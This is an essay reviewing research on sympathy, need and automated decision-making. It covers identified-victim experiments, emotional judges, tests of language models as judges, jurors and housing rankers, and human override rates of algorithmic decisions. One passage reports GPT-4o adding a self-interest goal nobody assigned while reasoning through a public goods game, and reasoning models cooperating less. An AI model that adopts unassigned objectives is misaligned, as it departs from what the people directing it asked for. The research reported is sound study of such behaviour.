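In the best-known demonstration, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic's *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), people could donate part of their payment for filling in a survey. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14, and those who received both gave $1.43. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the researchers tried to correct this kind of inconsistency by teaching people about it. The people they taught gave less to the identified child and no more to the statistical victims.

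The result of the teaching is awkward for Bloom because, if it holds, getting people to think more carefully removed their sympathy without replacing it, which is what critics of calculation fear.

But the identified victim effect is now in doubt. Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2007 study and found no support for the effect. Whether the victim was identifiable explained 0.0% of the variation in giving, with a 95% confidence interval that reached only 0.3%, according to FORRT's replication atlas entry *Sympathy and callousness*. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated a 2005 experiment that had limited the effect to single victims and attributed it to empathic emotions. They tested 2,003 Americans online and found no evidence that people would contribute more to one identified victim than to one unidentified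 victim, according to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*. Neither Bloom's side nor anyone who cites the experiments as proof that calculation makes people callous should treat the effect as settled, though these failed replications don't show that human sympathy is impartial.

### Football results and juvenile sentences

Evidence from courts raises a different problem with emotional decision-makers. Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, examined the sentences that 209 Louisiana judges gave 9,234 first-time offenders aged 10 to 17 during weeks of the football season between 1996 and 2012. Much of the state follows the Louisiana State University (LSU) team. The researchers used bookmakers' predicted margins to account for the expected result of each game, so they could treat the remaining variation as close to random. If sentences differed after an unexpected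 loss, the loss was the likely cause.

LSU lost 14 of the 122 games that bookmakers expected it to win by four points or more. In the working week after these upsets, sentences were about 32 days longer than after games that LSU won as expected, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 58 days. The average sentence, including probation and custody, was 514 days. The effect was gone by the second week. Losses in close games and unexpected wins had no detectable effect, and an upset did not change a child's chance of going into custody. Upset losses by five prominent teams from elsewhere made no difference.

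| Group | Extra days after an upset loss | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 32 | 13 |
| Judge took a bachelor's degree at LSU | 72 | 26 |
| Judge took a bachelor's degree elsewhere | 11 | 18 |
| Black defendants | 43 | 15 |
| White defendants | 5 | 22 |

When Eren and Mocan left football out of the analysis, Black and White defendants received similar sentences for similar offences. Black children appeared to receive most of the extra days after an upset, though the difference between the two groups was significant only at the 10% level.

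The study's result depends on a small number of weekends, because the upset weeks contain 781 sentences but only 14 games. The records omit cases that judges dismissed, and the researchers can't rule out that prosecutors, lawyers or defendants behaved differently after a loss. They found that the result survived many checks, including one that removed the seasons around Hurricane Katrina. A more famous study, which reported that parole judges became more lenient after a food break, needs similar caution. Eren and Mocan note that critics questioned whether the order of its cases was random.

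Bloom's critics could fairly say that these judges were upset about a game, not overcome by empathy, and that an hour spent imagining the child's life might have made them kinder. But anyone who can be moved by a child's distress is also open to moods that have nothing to do with the child, so an agency that wants sympathetic officials has to accept that risk. The officials can't be relied on to notice when a mood carries over from one matter to another. Rent software doesn't have moods, and its consistency is a real advantage for a defendant who would otherwise come before an LSU graduate upset about a loss.

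### What a decision about benefits or bail requires

Of the three things that noticing need can mean, a caring relationship most plausibly requires emotion. Most people would say that a nurse who felt nothing for anyone did not care about her patients, however well she treated them. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) gives psychotherapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness as settings where feeling cared for is associated with better health. A benefits office doesn't owe claimants a caring relationship. A claimant who meets the conditions is entitled to her money even if the clerk dislikes her, which is part of what makes it a right rather than a favour.

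Bail is a harder case, because a judge who refuses it puts a person in jail. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that in such high-stakes cases someone must appreciate what the decision means for the person's life and take responsibility for it, even if a machine would have reached the same answer. She thinks such a decision "ought not leave us cold". But most of what she asks for is conduct. A judge may feel very little for the fortieth defendant of the day and still listen to him, understand that he will lose his job if he spends a week in jail, give her reasons and answer for the ruling. Strong feeling doesn't guarantee that a judge will do any of this. So bail decisions plausibly require an answerable person who understands the stakes, but it is less certain that they require fellow-feeling.

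Detecting need doesn't require emotion in principle. Psychopathic patients can read distress, and the hospital algorithm identified more of the sickest patients once its designers had it predict illness instead of cost. But in practice, officials often learn of a need only if someone tells them. Montemayor and colleagues cite studies in which patients dropped emotional hints and held back the facts until they sensed that the doctor had noticed the hints. The family fleeing violence might do the same with a caseworker, in which case a sympathetic manner would help the caseworker get the facts. Some claimants, though, are ashamed of their situation and may find it easier to type it into a form, so an agency would have to test which approach gets more information.

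Benefits and bail decisions require the decision-maker to be moved by need in the sense that need changes the outcome. In a person, emotion may cause that change, as Damasio thinks. In software, a weight on severity has the same effect, provided that someone cared enough, or had a legal duty, to include it. But a weight covers only the troubles its designers foresaw. When a letter mentions something that no rule lists, such as a brother's funeral on the day of a missed appointment, the decision-maker has to see that it matters. People plausibly do this partly by feeling, and this is the strongest argument for emotion in these decisions. The argument assumes that nothing else can make an unlisted fact stand out. That assumption can be tested with a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing about grief and hardship.

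## Do language models ignore need and sympathy when they decide?

Suppose someone writes to explain that they missed an appointment because their brother's funeral was that day. A language model deciding the case has learned from a great deal of writing in which people accept such a death as a good excuse, but the letter may still not change its decision. Researchers have only begun to study whether it does.

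The argument about objectives also applies less neatly to language models. Developers do start with a numerical objective, but it concerns text. For a passage of words $w_1, \dots, w_n$, they adjust the model to make

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

as small as possible, which means giving a high probability to each word that actually comes next. They then train the model further towards answers that human raters prefer. With reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, they also reward correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as those in mathematics.

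None of these quantities is about tenants or evictions. When a housing office asks the finished model which of two families should get a flat, nobody has written down how much an illness counts, whereas the rent scheme's designers in effect did. The weight the model gives to illness comes from its training and the office's instructions. It could be large or small, because the training text includes novels and charity appeals but also statutes, benefits manuals and judgments in which officials justify their decisions by rules. The practical way to measure that weight is to change one fact in a case and see whether the answer changes.

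Experiments on legal decisions have mostly varied how sympathetic a person seems, which is different from how badly off the person is. An official who responded only to sympathy would favor a charming man with ample savings over a rude man about to lose his home.

### A war-crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal comes from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (Posner and Saran 2025, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*). The four versions of the appeal vary in whether the defendant comes across as more or less sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision fits precedent.

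Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn reported in 2016 that the defendant's portrayal had a large effect on the judges' decisions and that precedent had no detectable effect. Law students who took the same test were influenced by precedent rather than by the portrayal, and so was GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried to make the model decide more like the judges by rewording its instructions, but failed.

These results are more reliable for the model than for the judges, because researchers can run a model as often as they like, but 31 judges spread over four versions leaves about eight for each. In the press, Tech.co's *Study* reports that GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%, and that a sympathetic defendant swayed the judges 65% of the time. The experiment couldn't have shown the 65% figure directly, because each judge saw only one version of the defendant.

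Posner has since suggested why a model trained on human writing might be so strict. In an April 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that AI learns the "official story" of law, meaning the formal reasoning in published opinions, without access to what actually influences judges. The original experiment fits this explanation, because the judges responded to the defendant but justified their decisions by precedent and policy. A model trained on such documents would learn to give precedent the weight that judges say they give it. Nobody has tested the explanation by changing the training text, so it remains a plausible guess.

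Whether the judges or the model did better is a separate question. A Washington Post column, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, remarked that the result shows either the fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom. The experiment provides little evidence about need, because the likeable defendant was no worse off than the other one and the appeal depended on a point of law. We can't infer how GPT-4o would treat an ill tenant from its indifference to the defendant's charm.

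### A car accident

Posner and Saran's next paper, *Silicon Formalism*, repeated a different experiment with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In the original experiment, 61 federal judges decided which state's law should govern a lawsuit over a car accident. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, explain that critics of American law on this question expect its open-ended standards to allow biased decisions.

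According to a French report, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, the experimenters varied where the accident happened, which party seemed more sympathetic, and the state where the court sat. Wyoming courts follow a fixed rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a looser standard that applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived.

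GPT-5 applied the legally correct law in 100% of cases and the judges in 52%, according to a passage from Posner and Saran that Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* quotes. Other models varied widely:

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
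| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

A model can score low by applying one rule rigidly, so a low score does not show humane discretion. For example, a model that applied the law of the accident site everywhere would get every Wyoming case right but get South Dakota cases wrong whenever the accident happened outside the parties' home state.

The finding on sympathy matters more here. Computertrends reports that neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party. The two experiments therefore gave different results for human judges, and only the war-crimes appeal supports the familiar contrast between judges who are swayed by sympathy and machines that are not. Posner and Saran describe the judges' apparent weakness as a strength, because people can depart from a strict rule that would produce a bad result. That may be true of judging in general, but in the accident case the judges' departures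 from the law did not favour the party the experimenters had made more sympathetic, so sympathy probably didn't cause them.

### Dogs in the restaurant

A decision-maker can ignore sympathy and still be flexible about rules. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs to prevent noisy interruptions, and a blind man comes in with a well-trained guide dog. He has broken the text of the rule without defeating its purpose. A customer who brings in an unruly pet monkey defeats that purpose, even though the text only bans dogs.

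In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) asked 115 people and several language models whether characters like these had broken the rule. Each saw four scenarios, and in each one the character violated the rule's text, its purpose, both or neither. The researchers also wrote new versions of published stories after the models' training data had been collected, to check that the models weren't repeating memorised answers.

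Text and purpose both affected every model's answers in this first study. In the new stories, people relied on the text a little less, which nobody had predicted. Its estimated effect fell from 3.08 to 2.78 on the agreement scale. All four models also relied on the text less, and they gave purpose more weight. Further experiments brought the total to 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 5, and the models remained sensitive to text and purpose when the instructions and the response scale changed.

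GPT-4o, which ignored the war-crimes defendant's portrayal, was also one of the four models in the first study, so simple literalism does not explain why it ignored the portrayal. It may separate considerations that lawyers treat as relevant, such as a rule's purpose, from those they treat as irrelevant, such as a defendant's charm. If so, a model might give need considerable weight wherever the rules make hardship relevant, as many benefit rules do.

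The restaurant stories can't confirm this, because the guide dog is quiet. A model could excuse the blind man because his dog disturbs no one, without giving weight to his need for it. A story with a noisy guide dog would distinguish between the two reasons.

### Defendants who address the jury

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested sympathy more directly, using newer models. Twenty models played jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. Each model answered as 12 jurors whose politics ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. In one case, a woman whose partner has died of a stab wound tells the jury that he had threatened her for weeks and came at her with a bottle. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and statements, and a practising lawyer reviewed them.

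Wu scored each verdict for severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15, then compared the scores with and without the statement. Five of the 20 models were more lenient on average after hearing from the defendant, and 15 were harsher. A selection shows the range:

| Model | Lighter verdict | Heavier verdict | No change | Average change in severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% | −0.55 |
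| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.4% | 7.0% | 85.5% | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% | +0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% | +0.39 |
| Qwen3 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% | +0.59 |

This is only partial evidence against the view that language models ignore need and sympathy. The statements did not change most verdicts, and some of the changes may be due to chance, since a model's output can vary between runs. But Wu points out that human jurors behave similarly. In a recent experiment, between 66% and 75% of jurors kept their first opinion. Psychologists have also found that emotional statements can harm a defendant by making her seem guilty or inconsistent.

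A statement also makes factual claims, as well as expressing feeling. If the jury believes there was a bottle, that supports a claim of self-defence. Wu's comparison doesn't distinguish a juror who gives no weight to the woman's fear from one who doubts her account. The difference matters to anyone who hopes a hearing will bring out missing circumstances.

The simulated jurors' decisions depended more on whether their background matched the defendant's than on any other single factor. They were harsher towards defendants from opposite backgrounds and more lenient towards people like themselves. That resembles the official who makes an exception for an applicant like his nephew. However, the models were playing assigned characters, so they may have reproduced what they had learned about partisan jurors, and might decide differently without those roles.

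A much smaller study suggests that models favour victims in a way that resembles sympathy. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, asked five models to rate the moral character of a student whose classmate borrowed her iPad and either returned it or broke it. All five rated her more highly when it was broken, by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.5 for people in earlier research. This is weak evidence because each condition had only ten runs, and the models only had to rate her character, not decide whether to give her something that someone else also wanted.

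### Ranking homeless households

Scarcity makes need hard to honour. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on this problem using real records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers choose between households much like A and B in the earlier housing example.

Pokharel and colleagues began with ten pairs of household profiles from a 2022 experiment by Kube and colleagues. In that experiment, 458 members of the public chose which household in a pair should get transitional housing, a scarce and intensive form of support, and which should get an emergency shelter. Some participants consistently favoured the household at higher risk of becoming homeless again, a style Pokharel and colleagues call vulnerability-oriented. Others consistently favoured the household at lower risk, a style they call outcome-oriented. Showing people a computer's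 risk predictions pushed undecided participants towards the outcome-oriented style.

The second style only roughly matches choosing by expected benefit. Household B had a lower risk than A and stood to gain more, but a household can also have a low risk because it would manage without help, and giving it a place would then achieve little.

Pokharel and colleagues gave language models the same pairs, ten times each, with different amounts of information about risk. They told the models that providers decide "based on household need and available resources", but not how much either should count. The models' choices were qualitatively similar to the public's, so on this test they did not show an indifference to need that is particular to machines. However, the comparison was with members of the public answering a survey, not with caseworkers.

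The second task was closer to the work of a housing office. The models ranked households using questionnaires that St. Louis services had collected between 2021 and 2024, with questions such as where a person sleeps most often. To keep the answers confidential, the researchers used only models they could run on their own computers. They had the models compare two households at a time, since models rank long lists unreliably, and sampled about 40% of the possible pairs. For 100 households, that would mean roughly 1,980 comparisons out of 4,950.

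A method called Rank Centrality turned the choices into a full ranking. It works like a token that moves at random between households, tending to move towards those that win their comparisons. In the long run, the token spends the most time on households that often beat other frequent winners, and those rank highest.

The rankings differed between runs of the same model and between models. They also differed from the scores that homelessness services use to measure vulnerability. Those scores predicted caseworkers' actual decisions poorly, and the models' rankings predicted them even less well.

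These disagreements don't all count equally against the models. Critics say that the main vulnerability questionnaire is biased against some groups and oversimplifies complex needs, so a ranking that departs from it could be better. Caseworkers' decisions are an uncertain standard too. In an earlier study, Pokharel, Das and Fowler found that caseworkers sometimes passed over more vulnerable households for ones that would gain more from intensive help. Neither point excuses a model that changes a family's place in the queue from one run to the next, because the family's need is the same in both runs and something else must have caused the change.

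Inconsistency between runs is a new problem. The rent software at least gave identical forms identical scores, which was its advantage over a judge whose decisions could be affected by a bad mood about football. A language model that ranks a family third on one run and thirtieth on another lacks that advantage, and it hasn't been shown to take better account of the family's circumstances.

### When the preferences go in circles

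In *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers return to the problem, add patients waiting in emergency departments, and distinguish two kinds of consistency.

The first is within a single run. A model may prefer household A to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case no ranking can respect all three choices. If $T$ is the number of such circular triples and $T_{\max}$ the largest number possible, the coefficient of consistency is

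$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}.$$

For a long list, $\zeta$ is close to $1 - 4r$, where $r$ is the share of triples that are circular. The three comparisons in a triple can come out in eight ways, two of them circular, so a model that chose at random each time would have $r = 1/4$ and $\zeta$ near 0. If one triple in twenty were circular, $\zeta$ would be about 0.8.

The second kind is agreement between runs. A standard measure, Kendall's $\tau$, takes the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Ten households make 45 pairs. If two runs put nine of those pairs in opposite orders, $\tau$ is $(36 - 9)/45 = 0.6$.

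A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, if a method ranked households at random and then answered every comparison according to that ranking, its answers would never conflict within a run, but its rankings would be worthless. In the tests on real data, Llama always had the best internal consistency, Qwen had the best agreement between runs, and DeepSeek often fell between them. An agency that checked only one measure could therefore choose the wrong model.

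As the lists of people grew longer, the final order kept getting more stable from run to run, but internal consistency levelled off and contradictions remained.

Passing both checks would not show that a model takes need into account. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent, so a model that always put household A last would score perfectly.

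### Does more reasoning make a model less generous?

Developers often improve a model's answers by having it reason for longer. If Weizenbaum was right to fear calculation, longer reasoning might make the model neglect need and sympathy even more. An experiment with economic games gives some support to that fear.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play a public goods game in groups of four. Each player can keep some points or put them into a common pot, which is doubled and shared equally. If a player contributes 100 points, each of the four gets 50, so she loses 50 while the group as a whole gains 100. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials. When the researchers made it work through 15 steps before answering, it contributed in 33%.

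They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies. They also used the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to give someone else.

| Models (ordinary / reasoning) | Contributed in public goods game | Average share given in dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96% / 20% | 50% / 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100% / 2% | 47% / 30% |
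| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 23% / 0% | 49% / 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 99% / 93% | 41% / 32% |

The reasoning models contributed less in every family, but Gemini's cooperation almost disappeared while Claude's barely fell. So the way a company trains its model seems to matter a great deal. Selfishness also reduced the players' own earnings when the game continued. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of four o1 players earned 740.

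A model can introduce an objective that no one assigned. In one trial, GPT-4o had to break the problem into steps itself. Its final step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, so it gave the player a goal and then reasoned towards it.

A housing officer, though, differs from the players in these games because she gives away the city's flats rather than her own points, and her salary doesn't depend on who gets them. Nobody in the games was poor or ill, either. The results show that longer reasoning can change what a model favours, but they don't establish that a reasoning model would neglect a tenant's illness. The models are also old by the standards of the field. When Nunes and colleagues varied reasoning effort in newer models, most applied rules the same way regardless of effort, but Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-oss gave more weight to a rule's purpose at higher effort.

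### Tests that are still missing

The evidence from 2026 models concerns simulated juries and rules about dogs and shoes. No one seems to have published a rerun of the war-crimes appeal on a model of that generation. The newest model in the accident experiment was Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, and the experiment found no effect of sympathy in people, so there was no human effect to compare the models with.

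None of these experiments has isolated need, either. A researcher could do so by holding constant what each household would gain and varying only how badly off it is. She could also estimate the unstated weight a model gives to need. Suppose household A is worse off than household B, and a place would cut A's risk by 10 points. She would raise B's reduction step by step until the model switched from A to B. A switch at 20 points would mean that the model counts each point for A about twice as much as a point for B, while a switch at 10 would mean that it gives A's greater need no weight. If the switching point varied from run to run, the model would have no stable weight for need.

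For the funeral letter, the researcher would instead compare how the model handles two files that are identical except for the sentence about the brother. The researcher would have to avoid asking the model whether the letter contains a good excuse, because asking that would direct it to the relevant sentence. The claim that only feeling makes an unlisted fact stand out is about cases where nobody has pointed to the fact.

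It is also unclear how far an agency could correct a model by instructing it. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o to respond to sympathy, but they were asking it to give weight to something the law treats as irrelevant. It may be much easier to get a model to put the most vulnerable household first where policy requires it.

Finally, these comparisons make people look better than they would in everyday work. Spamann and Klöhn gave their judges 55 minutes for a single appeal on one legal issue, far more time than an overworked benefits official has for a file. The caseworkers' decisions in St. Louis come closest to ordinary working conditions, and neither the language models nor the official scores predicted them well.

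## How often do human reviewers change automated decisions?

Agencies can't yet rely on scoring software or a language model to account for need, so a lot depends on the people who check the output. A reviewer can restore what the system left out only by overriding the system's decision. The simplest measure of how often this happens is the override rate, the number of overrides divided by the number of cases reviewed.

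Published rates range from under 1% to about 30%, but researchers measured them in different ways and in very different kinds of work.

### Polish job centres

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The software calculated each person's profile from the answers to 24 questions. It already held eight answers, such as age and length of unemployment, and a counsellor interviewed the person and picked the other 16 from fixed lists. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. Those in the third profile, about a third of the unemployed, could not use any of the regular programmes, and the job centres had nothing else to offer most of them.

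Counsellors could change the profile if they typed in a justification. They did this in 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 ministry document that the two researchers cite. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once. Both figures can be true because there were about 234 unemployed people for each counsellor in 2014, and 0.58% of 234 is between one and two. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives a similar rate of just under 1 in 100, and reports that the government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after a defeat in the Constitutional Court.

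Counsellors had more influence over the results than the 0.58% override rate suggests, because they also chose most of the answers. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work, and homelessness wasn't among the 22 possible answers. A counsellor told the researchers that for a homeless person she chose "too much competition" if the main problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and poor job-seeking skills and self-presentation if it seemed to be hygiene. Her choice could change the score, but the override rate counts only changes people make after the system produces its output.

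### Cigna's bulk denials

The best-known figure about hasty review measures the time spent on each claim, not how often reviewers overrode the system. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that compares the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair isn't on Cigna's list, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors for denial on medical grounds. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

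Former employees said Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

The reported figures count denials but not the flagged claims that doctors decided to pay, so we can't calculate an override rate from them. We can infer that the rate was probably close to zero, since a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't have read the file.

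Patients sued Cigna, and the court has not yet decided whether the reporting is accurate. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) mentions the 1.2 seconds only in summarising the patients' claims, and the judge had to treat their factual allegations as true at that stage. He also found that three of the six plaintiffs had no evidence that Cigna had used PxDx on their claims.

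The patients alleged that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the algorithm. The judge held that an insurer breaks such a promise if an algorithm decides and the medical director merely "pushes the button", but he did not find that Cigna's doctors worked this way. According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, both sides were still collecting evidence, and the two remaining plaintiffs had yet to file their brief asking to represent other patients.

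### Parole and bail in the United States

Officials in American criminal justice override scores much more often. Assamidanov and Powell studied people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015 in *Striking a Balance* (2023). Each person had a risk score from 1 to 10. The department's software recommended standard supervision for scores up to 5, high for 6 to 8, and specialised for 9 and 10, but a parole officer could choose a different level. The study examined 8,352 cases with scores next to one of these cut-offs, and officers overrode the recommendation in 2,195 of them, or 26%.

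This rate probably overstates how often officers disagreed with the software overall. A parolee who scores 5 is one point away from stricter supervision, so an officer needs little extra information to move him up. If officers never overrode scores further from a cut-off, the rate across all of the more than 25,000 people in the data would be about 9%.

It is also unclear how many of these overrides were lenient. The paper reports 1,254 overrides in one direction and 941 in the other, but its tables are inconsistent about which number refers to the harsher decisions. Either way, at least 941 overrides were harsher, putting a parolee under closer supervision than the software recommended. The study is a working paper, and Powell worked for the department that supervised the parolees.

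For bail, the best figure comes from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest if released. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges who received the PSA's recommendation followed it 70% of the time, so they departed from it in about 30% of cases. The review also cites studies of bail and felony sentencing that found frequent overrides.

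A judge can follow a recommendation without deferring to it. For example, a judge who releases a first-time shoplifter would probably have done so without a score. The trial compared cases in which judges had the PSA with cases in which they didn't, and judges' error rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. Much of the 70% may therefore be decisions that judges would have made anyway.

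| Field and place | Years of data | What the reviewer saw | Override rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling of the unemployed, Poland | 2014–15 | The calculated profile, after interviewing the person and entering most of the answers | 0.58% | Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska |
| Medical claims at Cigna, US | 2022 | A flagged claim; no patient file, according to former employees | Unknown; 1.2 seconds per denial | ProPublica |
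| Parole supervision, Georgia, US | Releases in 2013–15 | Risk score and recommended level, plus the officer's own information | 26% of cases next to a cut-off | Assamidanov and Powell |
| Bail, US | Trial began in 2017 | PSA recommendation, plus the case before the judge | About 30% | Dyevre and Shahvaroughi |

The reviewers in the table had different amounts of time, information and authority, and the systems may have made mistakes at different rates, so the override rates alone don't show that judges were more conscientious than Polish counsellors. A 30% override rate would be alarming if the recommendations were nearly always right.

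### Two scores for the same applicant

A recent experiment in college admissions shows, better than an override rate can, whether a model influenced reviewers or they simply agreed with it. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, worked with a selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models to predict from an application whether the university would admit the applicant. Both used the same method, but one was trained on one earlier year of decisions and the other on two.

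The models were about equally accurate overall, but their scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which score the admissions officers would see. This let them test the effect of a worse score without knowingly using an inferior model to score anyone.

They measured what they call algorithmic sensitivity. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the university admits applicant $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $H_i$ and $L_i$ be the higher and lower of that applicant's two scores. Then

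$$\text{AS} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_i(H_i) - Y_i(L_i)\,\right],$$

averaged over the applicants on whom the models disagreed. If officers admitted 40% of these applicants when they saw the higher score and 30% when they saw the lower one, the sensitivity would be 10 percentage points. The actual estimate was 0.42 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.21).

Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw largely didn't affect their decisions. That seems fair for large effects, but the experiment can't rule out a modest one. Places were scarce, and officers admitted about 4% of the applicants in question when they saw the lower score. The standard error of 0.33 percentage points gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of roughly −0.2 to 1.1 points. At the upper end, being scored by the more favorable model would raise an applicant's chance of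 admission from about 4% to 5%, an increase of about a quarter. In almost half of the disagreements, the two scores were only one step apart. The results for larger gaps went in both directions.

The officers worked under unusually good conditions for independent judgment. The score didn't recommend a decision, and the university didn't use it as a cut-off. Officers also had recommendation letters, which the models lacked. By contrast, a Polish counsellor had a few minutes and a profile that would stand unless she justified changing it. The experiment shows that experts can form their own view despite a score, but not how often reviewers do so elsewhere. It also didn't test what the officers responded to instead, so we don't know whether an applicant's hardship was a factor.

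### Appeals

First-line reviewers see whatever the system sends them, whereas appeals are brought by the person affected, who can supply new facts. Nick van Terheyden, a Cigna patient, appealed after the company refused to pay $350 for a blood test. ProPublica reports that the test had confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he probably couldn't have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified.

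Van Terheyden is a doctor, and few patients are as persistent. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers often require doctors to get approval, called prior authorisation, before a treatment. The health policy organisation KFF analysed the insurers' reports to the government in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025). Insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7% of those they reconsidered.

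Of every 1,000 denials, about 117 led to an appeal, and 96 of those appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore reversed more than eight in ten of the denials that were appealed, but fewer than one in ten of all denials.

Neither figure gives the share of denials that were wrong. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake and all the other denials were sound, about 10% were wrong. If the denials nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the share was about 82%. The true share is probably in between, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, but also when they have a determined doctor or the energy to fight. In a 2023 letter to Cigna, quoted by ProPublica, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited a similar overturn rate of about 80% for denied prior authorisations. She argued that if Cigna's commercial insurance was anything like this, policyholders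 were paying for care their contracts should cover.

The Medicare Advantage figures also don't separate denials that software produced from those that staff made unaided, so they don't directly measure how often people correct machines. Some overturned denials were reasonable when the insurer made them, because the doctor had left out a document and later sent it with the appeal. A first-line reviewer with the same incomplete file could not have supplied that document.

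### The arithmetic of an override rate

Suppose an agency's software makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong. A reviewer checks all 10,000. She corrects 100 of the wrong ones (20%) and wrongly changes 95 of the 9,500 correct ones (1%). That makes 195 overrides, a rate of 1.95%.

A second reviewer changes 195 decisions at random without reading anything, so his override rate is also 1.95%. Since 5% of all the decisions are wrong, about 10 of his overrides correct a mistake and about 185 create one.

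| Reviewer | Overrides | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes created | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Catches 20%, wrongly changes 1% | 195 | 100 | 95 | 495 |
| Changes 195 at random | 195 | 10 | 185 | 675 |
| Changes only wrong decisions | 195 | 195 | 0 | 305 |

The first reviewer is skilled, finding ten times as many mistakes as the random one. But her review leaves the agency with only five fewer wrong decisions than it would have with no review. When mistakes are rare, even a small tendency to change correct decisions adds many new mistakes, because there are so many more correct decisions than wrong ones.

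In general, let $e$ be the share of decisions that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer changes, and $f$ the share of correct decisions that she changes. Her override rate is

$$r = e\,c + (1-e)\,f.$$

An agency that knows only $r$ can't work out the other three. The reviewer reduces the number of mistakes if $e\,c > (1-e)\,f$, or equivalently if

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{1-e}{e}.$$

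If 5% of decisions are wrong, the right-hand side is 19, so a reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a correct one. The first reviewer's ratio is 20, so she barely meets this condition.

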